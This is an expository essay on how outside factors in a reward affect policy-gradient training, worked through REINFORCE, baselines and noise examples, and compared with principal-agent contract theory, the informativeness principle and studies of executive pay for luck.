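# Controllability of outcome measures in training signals for AI systems

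## How a reward changes a policy, and what an outside factor does to it

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and evaluation. The system acts, a person or a program computes a number from what happened, and a learning rule adjusts the system so that actions followed by high numbers become more probable. The number is an outcome measure, and it often also depends on things like the weather, the moves of other agents or the difficulty of the problem. Such an influence is an outside factor if the system's actions do not affect it. When a measure depends on many outside factors, training on it may be wasteful or even pointless. Economists have a similar worry about pay, where the informativeness principle says that a signal's value depends on the information it adds about the employee's action. For a machine that learns from rewards, one short calculation gives much of the answer.

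Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) give an everyday example in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Alice, who is learning to play football, joins a friendly game with children she has never met. She plays below her best and makes some mistakes, but her partner Megan is a strong player and scores the winning goal. If Alice learned from the result alone, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, she would do more of everything she did in that game, including the mistakes. She can still learn from results over a season with many different partners, because she will win more often when she plays well. The more her partners affect the results, the longer this will take, but she can learn faster by keeping a record of who her partners were.

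### From reward to policy gradient

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In present systems it is usually a neural network, and its parameters are the network's adjustable numbers. The reward is the outcome measure as the learning rule receives it. The goal of training is a high expected reward, which is the reward averaged over the policy's random choices and everything that happens outside the policy. The policy gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises this average fastest.

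Nobody has a formula for the way a football match turns actions into results, so the gradient has to come from samples. Take a single situation. Write π(a) for the probability of action a, and R(a) for the average reward that follows it. The expected reward is the sum of π(a) R(a) over all actions. Only π(a) depends on the parameters, so the gradient is the sum of ∇π(a) R(a), where ∇ stands for the derivative with respect to the parameters. Now ∇π(a) equals π(a) ∇ log π(a), and with this substitution the sum becomes an average over actions that the policy actually samples:

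gradient of expected reward = E( r · ∇ log π(a) )

Here r is the reward on one trial and E is the average over trials. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls the substitution the log-derivative trick and the factor ∇ log π(a) the score function, a term from statistics. The score of an action is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more probable. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) traces the method to work on simulation from 1968 and 1969, before its use in AI.

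Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, built a family of learning rules for neural networks on this formula and named it REINFORCE. After each trial the rule changes every parameter w by

Δw = α (r − b) ∂ log π(a) / ∂w

The step size α sets how far the parameter moves. The rule subtracts a baseline b from the reward r to reduce noise, and r − b estimates the advantage, or how much better the action did than the baseline. Williams proved that, with one step size for all parameters, the average update equals α times the gradient of expected reward. The proof does not require a model of the environment, and the rule does not separate the part of r that the action produced from the part that came from elsewhere.

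The theorem gives only a direction in which to change the policy. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that the gradient is local and does not guarantee a globally optimal policy.

### The expected update is a covariance

The average score is always zero. It is the sum of π(a) ∇ log π(a) over all actions, which equals the derivative of the sum of their probabilities. That derivative is zero because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are.

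The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Since one of the averages is zero here, the second part vanishes and

expected update = α · Cov( r, ∇ log π(a) )

On average, training changes the policy only to the extent that the reward varies with the choice of action. Williams likewise observed that such training rules work essentially by measuring the correlation between variations in behaviour and the resulting variations in performance.

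Suppose the reward is the sum of a part that depends on the action and a part z that is independent of the action in the given situation. The covariance of z with the score is zero, so z does not affect the expected update, however large it is. For the same reason, a baseline b that does not depend on the action can be subtracted from the reward. Subtracting it changes the expected update by b times the expected score, which is zero, so it changes the variance of the updates but not their mean.

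Neuroscientists have studied what happens without this protection, because a synapse's activity is not guaranteed to average to zero. *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, a review of how rewards might change connections between neurons, expresses the average change under a policy-gradient rule as the covariance between reward and activity. For a rule that subtracts neither mean, it adds a second term, the mean reward times the mean activity. That term pushes the connection in one direction whether or not the activity had anything to do with the reward. In *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity*, Loewenstein (2008) simulated a two-choice model in which the strength of a connection only fluctuated while the mean was subtracted exactly. When a 10% error in the subtraction was introduced after 300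 trials, the strength climbed steadily. A policy-gradient rule in machine learning avoids this drift because the training program can compute the policy's probabilities, so the score averages to zero by construction, as long as those probabilities are the ones that produced the actions.

### Two actions and a lot of noise

A small example shows how the noise hinders learning. A policy has one parameter w and chooses between actions A and B. It picks A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), the logistic function. The score is 1 − p after A and −p after B. At w = 0 the two actions are equally likely, and the score is +1/2 or −1/2. Without noise, the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. An outside factor adds independent noise with mean 0 and variance 9 to every reward. The noise has a standard deviation of 3, three times the difference in reward that the policy should learn.

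The expected gradient is 1/2 · 1/2 · 1 for A plus 1/2 · (−1/2) · 0 for B, or 1/4, and the noise does not affect it. With the mean reward of 1/2 as the baseline, a single estimate equals 1/4 plus the score times the noise, so its variance is 1/4 · 9 = 9/4 and its standard deviation is 1.5. If the noise is normally distributed, a single estimate has the right sign only about 57% of the time. Averaging over 144 samples divides the standard deviation by 12, which gives a standard error of 0.125, half the size of the gradient. The average then has the wrong sign only about 2% of the time.

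Suppose next that the training program records a factor that explains 75% of the noise, and that it can compute the factor's effect on the reward. Including this effect in the baseline is called filtering. It reduces the variance of the noise to 9/4 and the variance of one estimate to 9/16, so 36 samples give the precision that previously required 144.

| What the rule subtracts | Variance of one estimate | Samples for a standard error of 0.125 |
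|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37/16 | 148 |
| Nothing, with 10 added to every reward | 477/16 | 1,908 |
| The mean reward | 9/4 | 144 |
| The mean reward and the effect of the recorded factor | 9/16 | 36 |

Subtracting the mean reward does little to reduce the effect of noise, saving only four samples out of 148. It is more useful when a constant has been added to every reward. If every reward were 10 points higher, the expected gradient would still be 1/4, but without a baseline each update would be a large step towards whichever action came up, and the steps would cancel only over many trials. Williams pointed out that the mean reward is not always the baseline that minimises the variance. If the policy already chose A nine times in ten, the mean reward would be 0.9 and the best constant baseline 0.1. Using the best baseline instead of the mean gains little here, because most of the variance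 comes from noise, and Williams reports that Peter Dayan found only a slight improvement in speed in simulations.

The recorded factor may be something the policy could not have known when it acted. Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, proved that a baseline can use all later values of an outside process without biasing the gradient, provided the process is independent of the actions. In one of their examples, an agent sends arriving jobs to one of two servers, and the best policy is to pick the shorter queue. A standard algorithm struggled to learn this because a burst of large jobs after a good decision made the decision look bad. When the baseline included the recorded arrivals, the variance of the gradient was 50 times lower and the reward in testing was 33% higher. The noisier estimate has the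 same mean, so in principle it only needs more data, but with limited training it produced a worse final policy.

Mesnard and colleagues state the condition more generally. The baseline may include information from after the action if, in the given situation, that information is independent of the action. The advantage estimate then has no higher variance than before. Megan's skill meets this condition in Alice's game. With such a strong partner, the expected result was close to +1, so the advantage of the win is close to 0 and Alice's habits barely change.

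Information that the action has changed does not qualify for use in the baseline. In the two-action example, a baseline that equals 1 after A and 0 after B predicts the reward very well, but subtracting it removes the entire difference between the actions. Only noise remains, so the expected update is zero.

### A reward made only of noise

If A and B are instead worth the same, the reward consists only of noise. The covariance and the expected update are then zero, but the individual updates are not. With a step size of 0.1 and p near one half, each update moves w by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.15, and these moves accumulate. After 100 updates, w is typically a little less than 1.5 from where it started. At w = 1.5 the policy would choose A 82% of the time, and at w = −1.5 only 18%, even though neither action is better.

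The effect of this wandering can also become permanent. Williams discusses a simple relative of the rule that adjusts p directly, uses rewards of 0 and 1, and has no baseline. With probability 1, this rule settles on a single action. It can settle on the worse action even when the expected step always points towards the better one, just as a biased random walk can end at the wrong barrier. If a coin toss unrelated to the action decides the reward, the expected value of p never changes, so a policy that starts with p at one half ends up always choosing A in half of all runs and always choosing B in the other half.

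### When the outside factor changes which action is best

The noise in these examples raised or lowered the reward by the same amount whichever action the policy took, but many outside factors affect the reward for some actions more than others. Suppose a policy decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it earns a reward of +1 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, because the umbrella is then a burden. Leaving it at home earns 0 either way. It rains on half of all days, and the policy's choices don't affect the weather.

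A policy with no information about the weather gets an expected reward of 0 whether it carries the umbrella or leaves it. The policy gradient depends only on the difference between these averages, so the expected update is zero at every value of p. The measure is still controllable in the usual sense, because the action changes its probability distribution. Leaving the umbrella gives 0 every day, while carrying it gives +1 or −1.

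Subtracting the effect of the weather does not solve the problem. At p = 1/2, the average reward is +1/2 on rainy days and −1/2 on dry days. Using these two values as a baseline is legitimate and halves the variance of the updates. But the estimate is then +1/4 on every rainy day and −1/4 on every dry day, and the average over all days is still zero. The baseline removes what the weather adds to the reward for both actions, but rain still reverses which action earns more.

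The remedy is to let the policy observe each morning whether it will rain, so that it can learn separate probabilities of taking an umbrella on rainy and dry days. The expected gradient is then +1/4 for the rainy-day parameter and −1/4 for the dry-day parameter. Training leads the policy to take an umbrella only on rainy days, which raises the average daily reward from 0 to 1/2. Mao and colleagues' formal model similarly distinguishes cases where the policy observes the current value of the outside process from cases where it does not. Their baseline is unbiased in both, but improving the baseline cannot give the policy the missing input.

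### Three meanings of "uncontrollable"

People who object that a system cannot control its reward may mean different things. Often they mean that one factor in the measure is outside the system's control, as Megan's skill is outside Alice's. The measure as a whole still responds to the system's action. If the outside factor is additive, training needs more samples, but recording the factor can eliminate much of the increase.

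A stronger complaint is that the system cannot affect any part of the measure, so the measure's distribution is the same for every policy. The covariance is then always zero, and neither more data nor a better baseline can give a useful direction for changing the policy.

This is easy to confuse with a measure that the policy could affect but currently does not. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses a small task that contains both. The first action selects one of two branches. On the "luck" branch, the final reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, regardless of the last action. On the "skill" branch, one choice of last action gives 1 and the other gives 0. A policy that chooses at random earns 1/2 on average on either branch, so the expected update for the first action is zero, just as if the choice of branch did not matter. But the last action on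 the skill branch does have a gradient. Once training has raised the probability of the rewarded choice there to 0.9, the skill branch earns 0.9 on average while the luck branch still earns 0.5, and the first action has an expected gradient of 0.1.

A policy can also fail to learn from a measure because its actions don't vary. *Choice-correlated activity fluctuations underlie learning of neuronal category representation* shows that, for neurons, if either the reward or the activity is deterministic, their covariance is zero and learning does not raise the expected reward. Similarly, a policy that always chooses action B gets no information about action A, even if A would earn a much higher reward. Learning also stalls when every sampled action earns the same reward, as happens in GRPO (group relative policy optimization, a method for training language models) when all the answers to a prompt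 fail. Zero covariance under the current policy therefore does not establish that the measure is uncontrollable. To find out, the developer has to change the policy or the task, for instance by making the policy try rarer actions or starting it on easier problems, and see whether the reward begins to vary with the action.

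## Paying managers for results they only partly control

The profit of a company's division depends on its manager's decisions, but also on interest rates, the price of raw materials and what competitors do. Under a traditional accounting rule, the controllability principle, a company judges people only on what they can control. *The Application of the Controllability Principle and Managers’ Responses* (Fischer, 2010) follows historians in tracing the rule to the early American railroads, whose managers worked far from head office. Charles Perkins, president of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad in 1885, argued that a company that holds a manager responsible for results must also give him nearly full power over the property that produces them. Solomons brought the principle into the management accounting literature in 1965, recommending that companies ignore matters outside a division's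 control when they appraise its management.

Much of the rule's appeal is fairness, since it seems unjust to cut a manager's pay because of a recession. Another argument for it is that people lose motivation when they can't affect their own evaluation, but the evidence for this is mixed. Fischer cites case studies in which breaking the rule caused tension, and others in which managers found the lack of control challenging and motivating. Emory Goizueta's *Managers’ performance measures and their work behavior* describes a survey of 432 managers by Fischer and three other researchers, who argue that less controllable measures can also have positive effects.

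The word "control" is also ambiguous. *Noncontrollable Costs and Responsibility Accounting* (1985) quotes a formulation by Baiman, in which a company evaluates a person only on the factors he controls. Baiman adds that people usually take this to mean the outcomes he affects. The two versions differ a lot in practice, because a manager affects her division's profit without controlling most of the factors behind it. In four experiments, Gay, Jackson and colleagues, in *Superior-Subordinate Divergence in Controllability Judgments*, found that superiors and subordinates can disagree about how controllable an outcome is even when its objective controllability is the same. Chua, Graaf and Kraus (2026), in *What Is This Thing Called Controllability?*, followed the redesign of a performance measurement system that swung between narrow and broad readings of the principle. It ended up unable to measure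 performance on complex environmental and social problems. The setting was the quality measurement of Swedish municipalities, according to Stockholm School of Economics' *What is controllability in municipality governance?*

### Hidden effort and a noisy result

Economists asked instead which contract gets good work at the lowest cost. Bengt Holmström gave the standard answer in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), and Steven Shavell proved part of it independently. In the model, an owner hires a manager who chooses a level of effort e. The owner cannot see e, only a result x that depends on both e and a random outside factor ε. In the simplest case, x = e + ε. The manager dislikes effort and is risk-averse, meaning she prefers a guaranteed salary to a gamble with the same average payout.

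If the owner could observe effort, he would pay a fixed salary on condition that the manager works hard. When effort is hidden, a fixed salary gives her no reason to work hard. Pay that depends on the result gives her a reason, but it also exposes her to ε. The owner has to raise her average pay to make up for that risk, so the best contract balances the risk against the incentive to work hard.

In his Nobel lecture, Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, solves a version with only two levels of effort, high (H) and low (L). If the owner is risk-neutral and wants high effort, the best payment s(x) for each result x satisfies

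1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ [1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)]

The manager's utility from pay s is u(s), and u′ is the extra utility from a little more pay. For a risk-averse manager, u′ falls as pay rises, so the left side rises with pay. The functions f_H(x) and f_L(x) give the probability of the result x under high and low effort. Their ratio is a likelihood ratio, a standard measure of evidence in statistics. The constant λ is just large enough for the manager to take the job, and μ is just large enough for her to choose high effort. Pay is therefore higher the more likely the result is under high effort relative to low effort.

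Suppose a project succeeds with probability 0.8 under high effort and 0.4 under low effort. The manager's utility from pay is 2√s, where s is in units of $10,000. High effort lowers her utility by 2 units, and she could get 6 units elsewhere. If the owner could see her effort, a salary of $160,000 would be enough. When he can't, her pay depends on the likelihood ratio of low to high effort, which is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 after a success and 0.6/0.2 = 3 after a failure. The conditions that she accepts the job and chooses high effort give λ = 4 and μ = 1, so she earns $202,500 for a success and $40,000 for a failure. Failure moves her pay further from $160,000 than success does because it is stronger evidence about her effort. Her average pay is $170,000, so hidden effort costs the owner $10,000.

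Holmström finds it surprising that the best contract pays the manager as if the owner were trying to infer her effort from the result. The owner already knows that she will choose high effort, because the contract makes it worth her while, so he learns nothing new about her effort from the result. But the contract has to motivate her before she acts, and a bonus gives her the most incentive for a given amount of risk if it is paid for results that high effort makes much more likely.

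In the 1979 paper, effort varies continuously, and the ratio f_a/f replaces the term in brackets. This ratio is the derivative of the log probability of the result with respect to the manager's action a. Both it and ∇ log π in the policy gradient are score functions in the statistical sense, but ∇ log π uses the probability of an action instead of a result.

### When a further signal is worth using

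Suppose the owner can also observe a signal y, such as a supervisor's report or the year's industry profits. The formula keeps its form, with the joint probability f(x,y) in place of f(x). Pay should depend on y if, for the same result x, different values of y change the likelihood ratio. They do not if the joint probability factorises as

f(x,y|e) = g(x|e) h(y|x)

The first factor, g, is the probability of the result x given effort, and h is the probability of the signal given x. Because h does not depend on effort, it cancels from the likelihood ratio. Once the owner knows x, the signal therefore adds no information about effort. If pay depended on the signal anyway, the manager would face a gamble at each x, which the owner could replace with a fixed payment that the manager values equally. Her incentives would stay the same, and because she dislikes risk, the fixed payment would cost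 the owner less on average.

Holmström proved that if the factorisation fails, the owner can always improve the contract by using y, provided that observing it is free. This is the informativeness principle: a signal is valuable if and only if it adds information about what the manager did, given the signals already in use. The result holds even if y is very noisy, because the owner can make pay depend on it only slightly, paying a little more when y is evidence of high effort and a little less when it isn't. For a small adjustment of size t, the gain in incentive is proportional to t and the cost of the extra risk to t², so the gain is larger when t is small enough.

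A signal can be informative in two ways. It can be direct evidence of effort, like a supervisor's report y = e + δ, where δ is the supervisor's error. It can also help the owner to interpret x, as industry profits do, because they are correlated with ε even though they contain no direct evidence of one manager's effort. In the example above, suppose that booms and slumps are equally common and affect the chance of success as follows, with the overall chances still 0.8 and 0.4.

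| Result | Probability with high effort | Probability with low effort | Pay if the contract ignores the market | Pay if it uses the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in a boom | 0.9 | 0.6 | $202,500 | $185,000 |
| Success in a slump | 0.7 | 0.2 | $202,500 | $216,000 |
| Failure in a boom | 0.1 | 0.4 | $40,000 | $16,000 |
| Failure in a slump | 0.3 | 0.8 | $40,000 | $61,000 |

The manager's pay should depend on the market even though she does not affect it. Whether she succeeds or fails, the result is more favorable evidence about her effort in a slump than in a boom. Tying her pay to the market lowers its average from $170,000 to about $169,100. The saving is small, and Holmström's theorem does not guarantee a larger one, because it establishes only that an informative signal has some value.

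Owners rarely observe market conditions directly, but they can compare their firm's results with those of similar firms in the same year. Economists call this relative performance evaluation. A manager's contract should take rivals' results into account for the same reason that Alice should record who her football partners were. Both help separate a person's own contribution from influences they don't control.

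### Control, given what else is known

Relative performance evaluation seems to violate the controllability principle, because it makes a manager's pay depend on other people's work. Antle and Demski (1988) reconciled the two in *The Controllability Principle in Responsibility Accounting* by redefining control. Under their definition, a manager controls a measure if her action changes its probability distribution conditional on the other measures the owner already observes.

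The market in the example meets this condition. Among successful projects, 44% occur in a slump if the manager works hard but only 25% if she doesn't, because a manager who doesn't work hard usually needs a boom to succeed. Her effort doesn't affect the market, but it affects how likely a slump is given that she succeeded. Conditional control is the same as informativeness, because it means that e appears in the factor h.

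In his Nobel lecture, Holmström reads the controllability principle as a rule to pay people on the most informative performance measure available. This differs a good deal from the traditional rule, which would exclude rivals' results. But it keeps some of the traditional rule's appeal to fairness, because subtracting the market's effect from a manager's result leaves a measure that depends more on her and less on luck.

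An example from Holmström's 1979 paper shows how excluding everything outside a person's control can discard evidence. A repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run before one of its parts breaks down, but the machine can also stop because of a component he doesn't control. If the owner can find out which part failed, the best contract pays the repairman more when the failure was outside his control. His pay still depends on how long the machine had been running, because a long run is evidence that he maintained the other parts well. In the example, an outside failure after 100 days earns the same pay as a failure of the repairman's own parts after 100 days plus their average life. This is because his own parts were still working when the outside failure happened and, given the example's probability distribution, could be expected to last another average lifetime.

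Insurance offers the opposite case, in which a person's actions affect a quantity that adds no information. Suppose good locks reduce the chance of a break-in from 10% to 5% but do not affect how much burglars take. A loss of any given size, whether $500 or $50,000, is then twice as likely without the locks. A break-in is evidence of carelessness, but the amount stolen adds nothing to that evidence. Holmström showed that with a risk-neutral insurer, the best policy has a fixed deductible, which the customer pays after any break-in, while the insurer covers the rest. Making the customer pay a share of larger losses would expose her to more risk without giving her a better reason to buy locks. If she could also reduce the amount stolen, for example by keeping valuables in a safe, the size of the loss would become informative and she should usually bear part of it.

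The total loss in this example is controllable in the ordinary sense, since locks change its distribution, while no single manager can control industry profits. An ordinary test of control would therefore wrongly put the size of a theft into the contract and wrongly leave industry profits out.

### How strong the incentive should be

The general formula can produce complicated contracts, and simple bonuses encourage manipulation. Holmström describes a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. If she is far below it near the end of the month, or has already reached it, she may delay sales so that they count toward the next month's target. A constant commission avoids this problem because every sale earns the same amount. In 1987 Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that this kind of linear contract is optimal in a model where the agent can adjust her effort as results come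 in.

In the linear contract, the result is x = e + ε, where e is the manager's effort and ε is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance σ². Effort costs the manager ½ce², so c determines how quickly the cost of extra effort rises. Her risk aversion is r, and she values a random salary at its mean minus ½r times its variance. The owner also observes an outside signal y, such as the industry's return, whose correlation with ε is ρ. He uses y to make the best linear prediction of ε and subtracts that prediction from x, which leaves noise with variance σ²(1−ρ²). The manager receives a fixed amount plus a share α of the adjusted result.

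An extra unit of effort earns her α and costs her ce, so she chooses e = α/c. The total value of the arrangement to both parties is the result of her effort, minus the cost of the effort and the cost of the risk:

e − ½ce² − ½rα²σ²(1−ρ²)

Substituting e = α/c and choosing the α that makes this as large as possible gives

α = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²(1−ρ²))

The fixed amount only divides this value between owner and manager. The incentive should be weaker if the manager is more risk-averse, her effort responds less to pay, or more noise remains after filtering.

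With r = c = 1 and σ² = 4, a contract without filtering gives the manager a fifth of any extra result, because 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. If the signal explains 75% of the noise, so that ρ² = 0.75, the remaining variance is 1 and her share rises to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Her effort also rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The total value of the arrangement rises from 0.1 to 0.25, compared with 0.5 if there were no noise.

In this example, filtering raises the variance of her pay from 0.2² · 4 = 0.16 to 0.5² · 1 = 0.25. Filtering makes each unit of incentive less risky, so the owner gives her a stronger incentive.

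Linear contracts can't use every kind of information. A signal might show how volatile a year was but not whether the volatility helped or hurt the firm. Such a signal is informative because it affects how much the owner should infer from x. But its correlation with ε could be zero, and the formula would then give it no value. Holmström noted in 1979 that when owners consider only a limited class of contracts, a signal's informativeness may not be enough to improve them.

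If the manager is risk-neutral, r = 0 and the formula gives α = 1 however noisy the result is. The owner can in effect rent her the business, so that she keeps the whole result and pays a fixed fee. Her income may swing widely from year to year, but she cares only about its average, which rises by one unit with each extra unit of effort. The noise does no harm, so there is no benefit in filtering it out. A real manager would need enough wealth to pay the fee in bad years. A policy trained to maximise expected reward resembles the risk-neutral manager at least in that its training objective depends only on the average.

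### Where filtering goes wrong

The case for filtering assumes that a manager decides only how hard to work. Many managers also decide how their firm should respond to outside conditions. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström advises against fully removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay, because that would distort investment and other important decisions.

The way a board adjusts an executive's pay for changes in the oil price affects her incentives. Suppose a new well would earn the company $30 million if the price rises and lose $10 million if it falls. If the board excludes all profit that came from a price rise, including the new well's, an executive who foresaw the rise gets no reward for drilling. If it subtracts only what the rise added to profits from existing wells, she still has an incentive to drill at the right time. The same restriction applies to baselines in reinforcement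 learning, which must not include anything that the action has changed.

This matters most when executives know things about the market that the board does not. Holmström's 1979 paper extends the model to a manager who learns about outside conditions after signing the contract but before choosing her effort. Only informative signals are valuable in this case, and they always are except in unlikely coincidences, so private knowledge does not by itself overturn the informativeness principle. But a board that filters out every effect of the market may also remove the reward for using that knowledge.

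Comparing colleagues creates a different problem, because they can affect each other's results. If a salesperson's pay depends on how far her sales exceed a colleague's, she gains as much by making him lose a sale as by making one herself. Helping him sell more lowers her pay. The two could also agree to work less, since if both sell ten units fewer, the difference between them stays the same and so does their pay. Holmström mentions the harm to cooperation and the risk of collusion. Comparison works best between people who face the same conditions but can't influence each other's results, such as managers of similar shops in different towns.

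When work involves several tasks, even an informative measure can be useless. *A teaching note on the controllability “Principle” and performance measurement* (Schwartz, Spires and Young, 2017) gives the example of workers who prepare parts before final assembly. If the quality of the finished product depends largely on how well the parts were prepared, and the company can measure the finished product reasonably well, a separate measure of the preparation may add nothing to the contract. This can be true even if the measure is free and contains unique information about the workers' effort.

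Arya, Glover and Radhakrishnan (2007), in *The Controllability Principle in Responsibility Accounting: Another Look*, found a similar result for two people who develop ideas together and then carry them out separately. The incentive they need for the separate work can be strong enough to motivate the joint work too. A measure of the team's performance is then unnecessary, even though each person conditionally controls it. They also analysed a case in which the employer takes a hidden action too. In that case it can be best to base the employee's pay on something that only the employer conditionally controls, because this gives the employer a reason to do its part. Holmström's theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes a single hidden action by one person.

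Rewarding a measure can also do damage when employees have a lot of control over it. The American bank Wells Fargo pressed branch managers hard to sell more products to each customer, and some of them opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The managers had plenty of control over the number of accounts, but according to Holmström the fake ones earned the bank only about $2.6 million, while the penalties came to $185 million. He concludes that an employee's ability to control a measure is not a sufficient reason to use it, and that firms should sometimes weaken incentives on things they can measure perfectly to protect work that is hard to measure.

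### Executives paid for luck

If boards followed the simple model of executive pay, chief executives would not gain from events that boards can observe but executives cannot influence. *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2001) tests this prediction. It models a firm's performance as p = a + δo + u, where a is the executive's contribution, o is an observable outside factor, δ is that factor's effect on the firm, and u is the remaining noise. The best contract in the simple model bases pay on p − δo, which removes the effect of observable luck.

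Bertrand and Mullainathan began with the 51 largest American oil companies between 1977 and 1994. The price of oil moved sharply in those years for reasons that no American executive controlled, such as Saudi Arabia's decision to increase production at the end of 1985. The researchers first estimated how much of each firm's performance the oil price predicted, and then how executives' pay responded to the predicted part. If firms had completely filtered the effect of oil prices out of pay, pay would not have responded to that part.

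Pay responded to luck about as strongly as to performance in general. A 1% increase in shareholder wealth raised pay by about 0.38% overall, and by about 0.35% when the increase came from the oil price. An extra percentage point of accounting return raised pay by 0.8% overall, and by 2.15% when it was due to luck. The 2.15% estimate has a standard error of 1.04 percentage points, so it is too imprecise to establish that luck raised pay more than other performance did, but it does rule out that luck was completely filtered out of pay.

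Oil companies are a difficult test case because Holmström uses their executives as an example of people whose pay should reflect the oil price. But Bertrand and Mullainathan found similar results in data on 792 large corporations from 1984 to 1991, using exchange rate movements and average industry performance as measures of luck.

Paying for luck could still be sensible. Executives may receive better outside offers when their industry does well, so a firm may have to raise their pay to keep them. A board may also want them to forecast outside events and respond to them. Bertrand and Mullainathan suspected instead that many executives had gained control over their own pay and could take more when good results made shareholders less watchful. To test this, they compared firms with stronger and weaker oversight. Each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by 23% to 33%,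 while oversight had little relation to pay for performance in general. If pay for luck were good policy, well-supervised firms should have used it at least as much as other firms. This is better evidence against the benign explanations than the oil results are, although firms with more large shareholders may also differ in other ways.

In the oil data, executives' pay and the oil price moved in the same direction in 12 of 17 years. In the other five, the price fell while pay rose, which hinted that firms reward executives for good luck more than they punish them for bad luck. Later studies reported the same pattern, and many economists took it as a sign that executives were enriching themselves.

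Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, challenged that finding with data from 1992 to 2014. They noted that such an analysis requires at least 17 decisions, including how to separate luck from skill and which measure of pay to use. They tried more than 200 combinations of reasonable choices, and fewer than 3% of the estimates showed a statistically significant asymmetry of the kind earlier studies had reported. They could reproduce the earlier result, but it disappeared after small changes to the method and in data from 2002 to 2014.

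Their result is consistent with Bertrand and Mullainathan's main finding, because pay can depend on luck in both directions. An executive who gains when the oil price rises and loses equally when it falls still bears a risk that her board could have removed from her pay.

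## What carries over from an employee to a learned policy

A firm that ties an executive's pay to the oil price has to pay her extra for bearing the risk, but a policy that learns from an equally noisy reward needs no such compensation. Several other assumptions of the contract model also fail in training, so whether each of its conclusions carries over depends on the assumptions behind it.

### The assumptions of the contract model

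The principal-agent model starts from a conflict of interest between an owner (the principal) and a manager (the agent). *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the standard version, in which the owner receives the value of the result and the manager alone bears the cost of her effort. In training, a policy bears no such cost unless the designer writes one into the reward, such as a deduction for long answers. A policy may have tendencies from earlier training that work against the new reward, but training changes those tendencies directly, whereas an employer can't change how much a manager dislikes work. The nearest thing to a cost of effort is a limit on resources. If a language model can write only so many words, using more on one part of a task leaves fewer for another.

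Risk aversion is also absent from the usual training objective, which depends only on the average reward. But hidden effort can be expensive for the principal even without risk aversion. Dütting and colleagues assume that both sides are risk-neutral and that payments can't be negative. In their main example, the better of two actions costs the agent 2 and earns the principal 6 on average, which leaves 4 to divide. The other action costs 1 and earns 4. To get the better action, the principal has to promise a payment of 3 for the best outcome, which has a probability of 5/6 after the better action and 1/2 after the other. The agent then receives 2.5 on average and keeps 0.5 after its costs, so the principal gets 3.5 instead of 4. If the principal could charge the agent a fee of 0.5, it would get the whole 4. A training program can use negative rewards, and rewards of either sign cost the developer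 nothing, so the developer doesn't have to weigh stronger incentives against higher wages.

A manager can turn down a job, so the contract has to be good enough for her to accept, but a policy cannot refuse to be trained. Adding a constant to every reward, the equivalent of raising a base salary, does not change the expected update. Some AI systems can decline to answer a question, but the designer rewards or penalises declining like any other action.

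A contract influences a manager through the pay she expects, so she has to know the pay rule before she acts. REINFORCE changes the policy after the action, and it works even on a small network that has no representation of the reward. This difference is less clear for larger models, which can represent a good deal about how a developer will grade them.

In the contract model, the owner knows how likely each result is under each action but does not see which action the manager took. In training, the program records every action and can compute its probability under the policy, but nobody knows the probabilities of the results. According to Dütting and colleagues, optimal contracts depend on perfect knowledge of probabilities and costs, and small errors can change them. The policy gradient does not require this knowledge because it is estimated from samples.

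This reversal changes what an informative measure is useful for. An owner uses profits as evidence about effort he can't see, but a training program already records what the policy did, so the measure has to provide evidence about how good it was. Half of the informativeness principle still applies, since measures that, taken together, have the same distribution after every action are useless in both settings. The other half is Holmström's guarantee that the owner can benefit from any informative signal, which doesn't carry over because it relies on the owner knowing which level of effort he wants and how the signal relates to it. If a developer adds an informative measure to the reward, training will raise that measure whether or not this helps. For example, the length of an answer is excellent evidence about what a language model did, but rewarding length produces long answers even when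 they are no better.

### More samples in place of higher pay

The case for filtering nevertheless carries over almost unchanged, because noise raises both the pay a manager requires and the number of samples a policy needs to learn. In the linear contract, a manager who has a risk aversion of 1 and receives half of the result must be paid 0.5 for bearing noise with a variance of 4, but only 0.125 if a signal explains 75% of that variance. Filtering out the same share of the noise also cut the samples needed in the two-action example by three quarters, because the payment and the number of samples are both proportional to the remaining variance.

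An owner has to pay for the employee's risk every year, and noise in the outcome measure permanently weakens the incentive that is best for him to offer. For a developer, noise is a problem only during training, and collecting enough samples makes the estimated gradient as accurate as the developer likes. Noise matters most when samples are slow or expensive to collect, as when a robot has to perform a physical task or a forecaster has to wait a month for the outcome.

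Some developers want a policy that avoids risk, which brings back part of the employee's problem. Suppose the objective is the average reward minus half its variance. An outside term that is independent of the action and of the rest of the reward adds the same variance to every policy, so the best policy stays the same. But if an objective penalizes risk more at low rewards than at high ones, even independent noise can change which policy is best.

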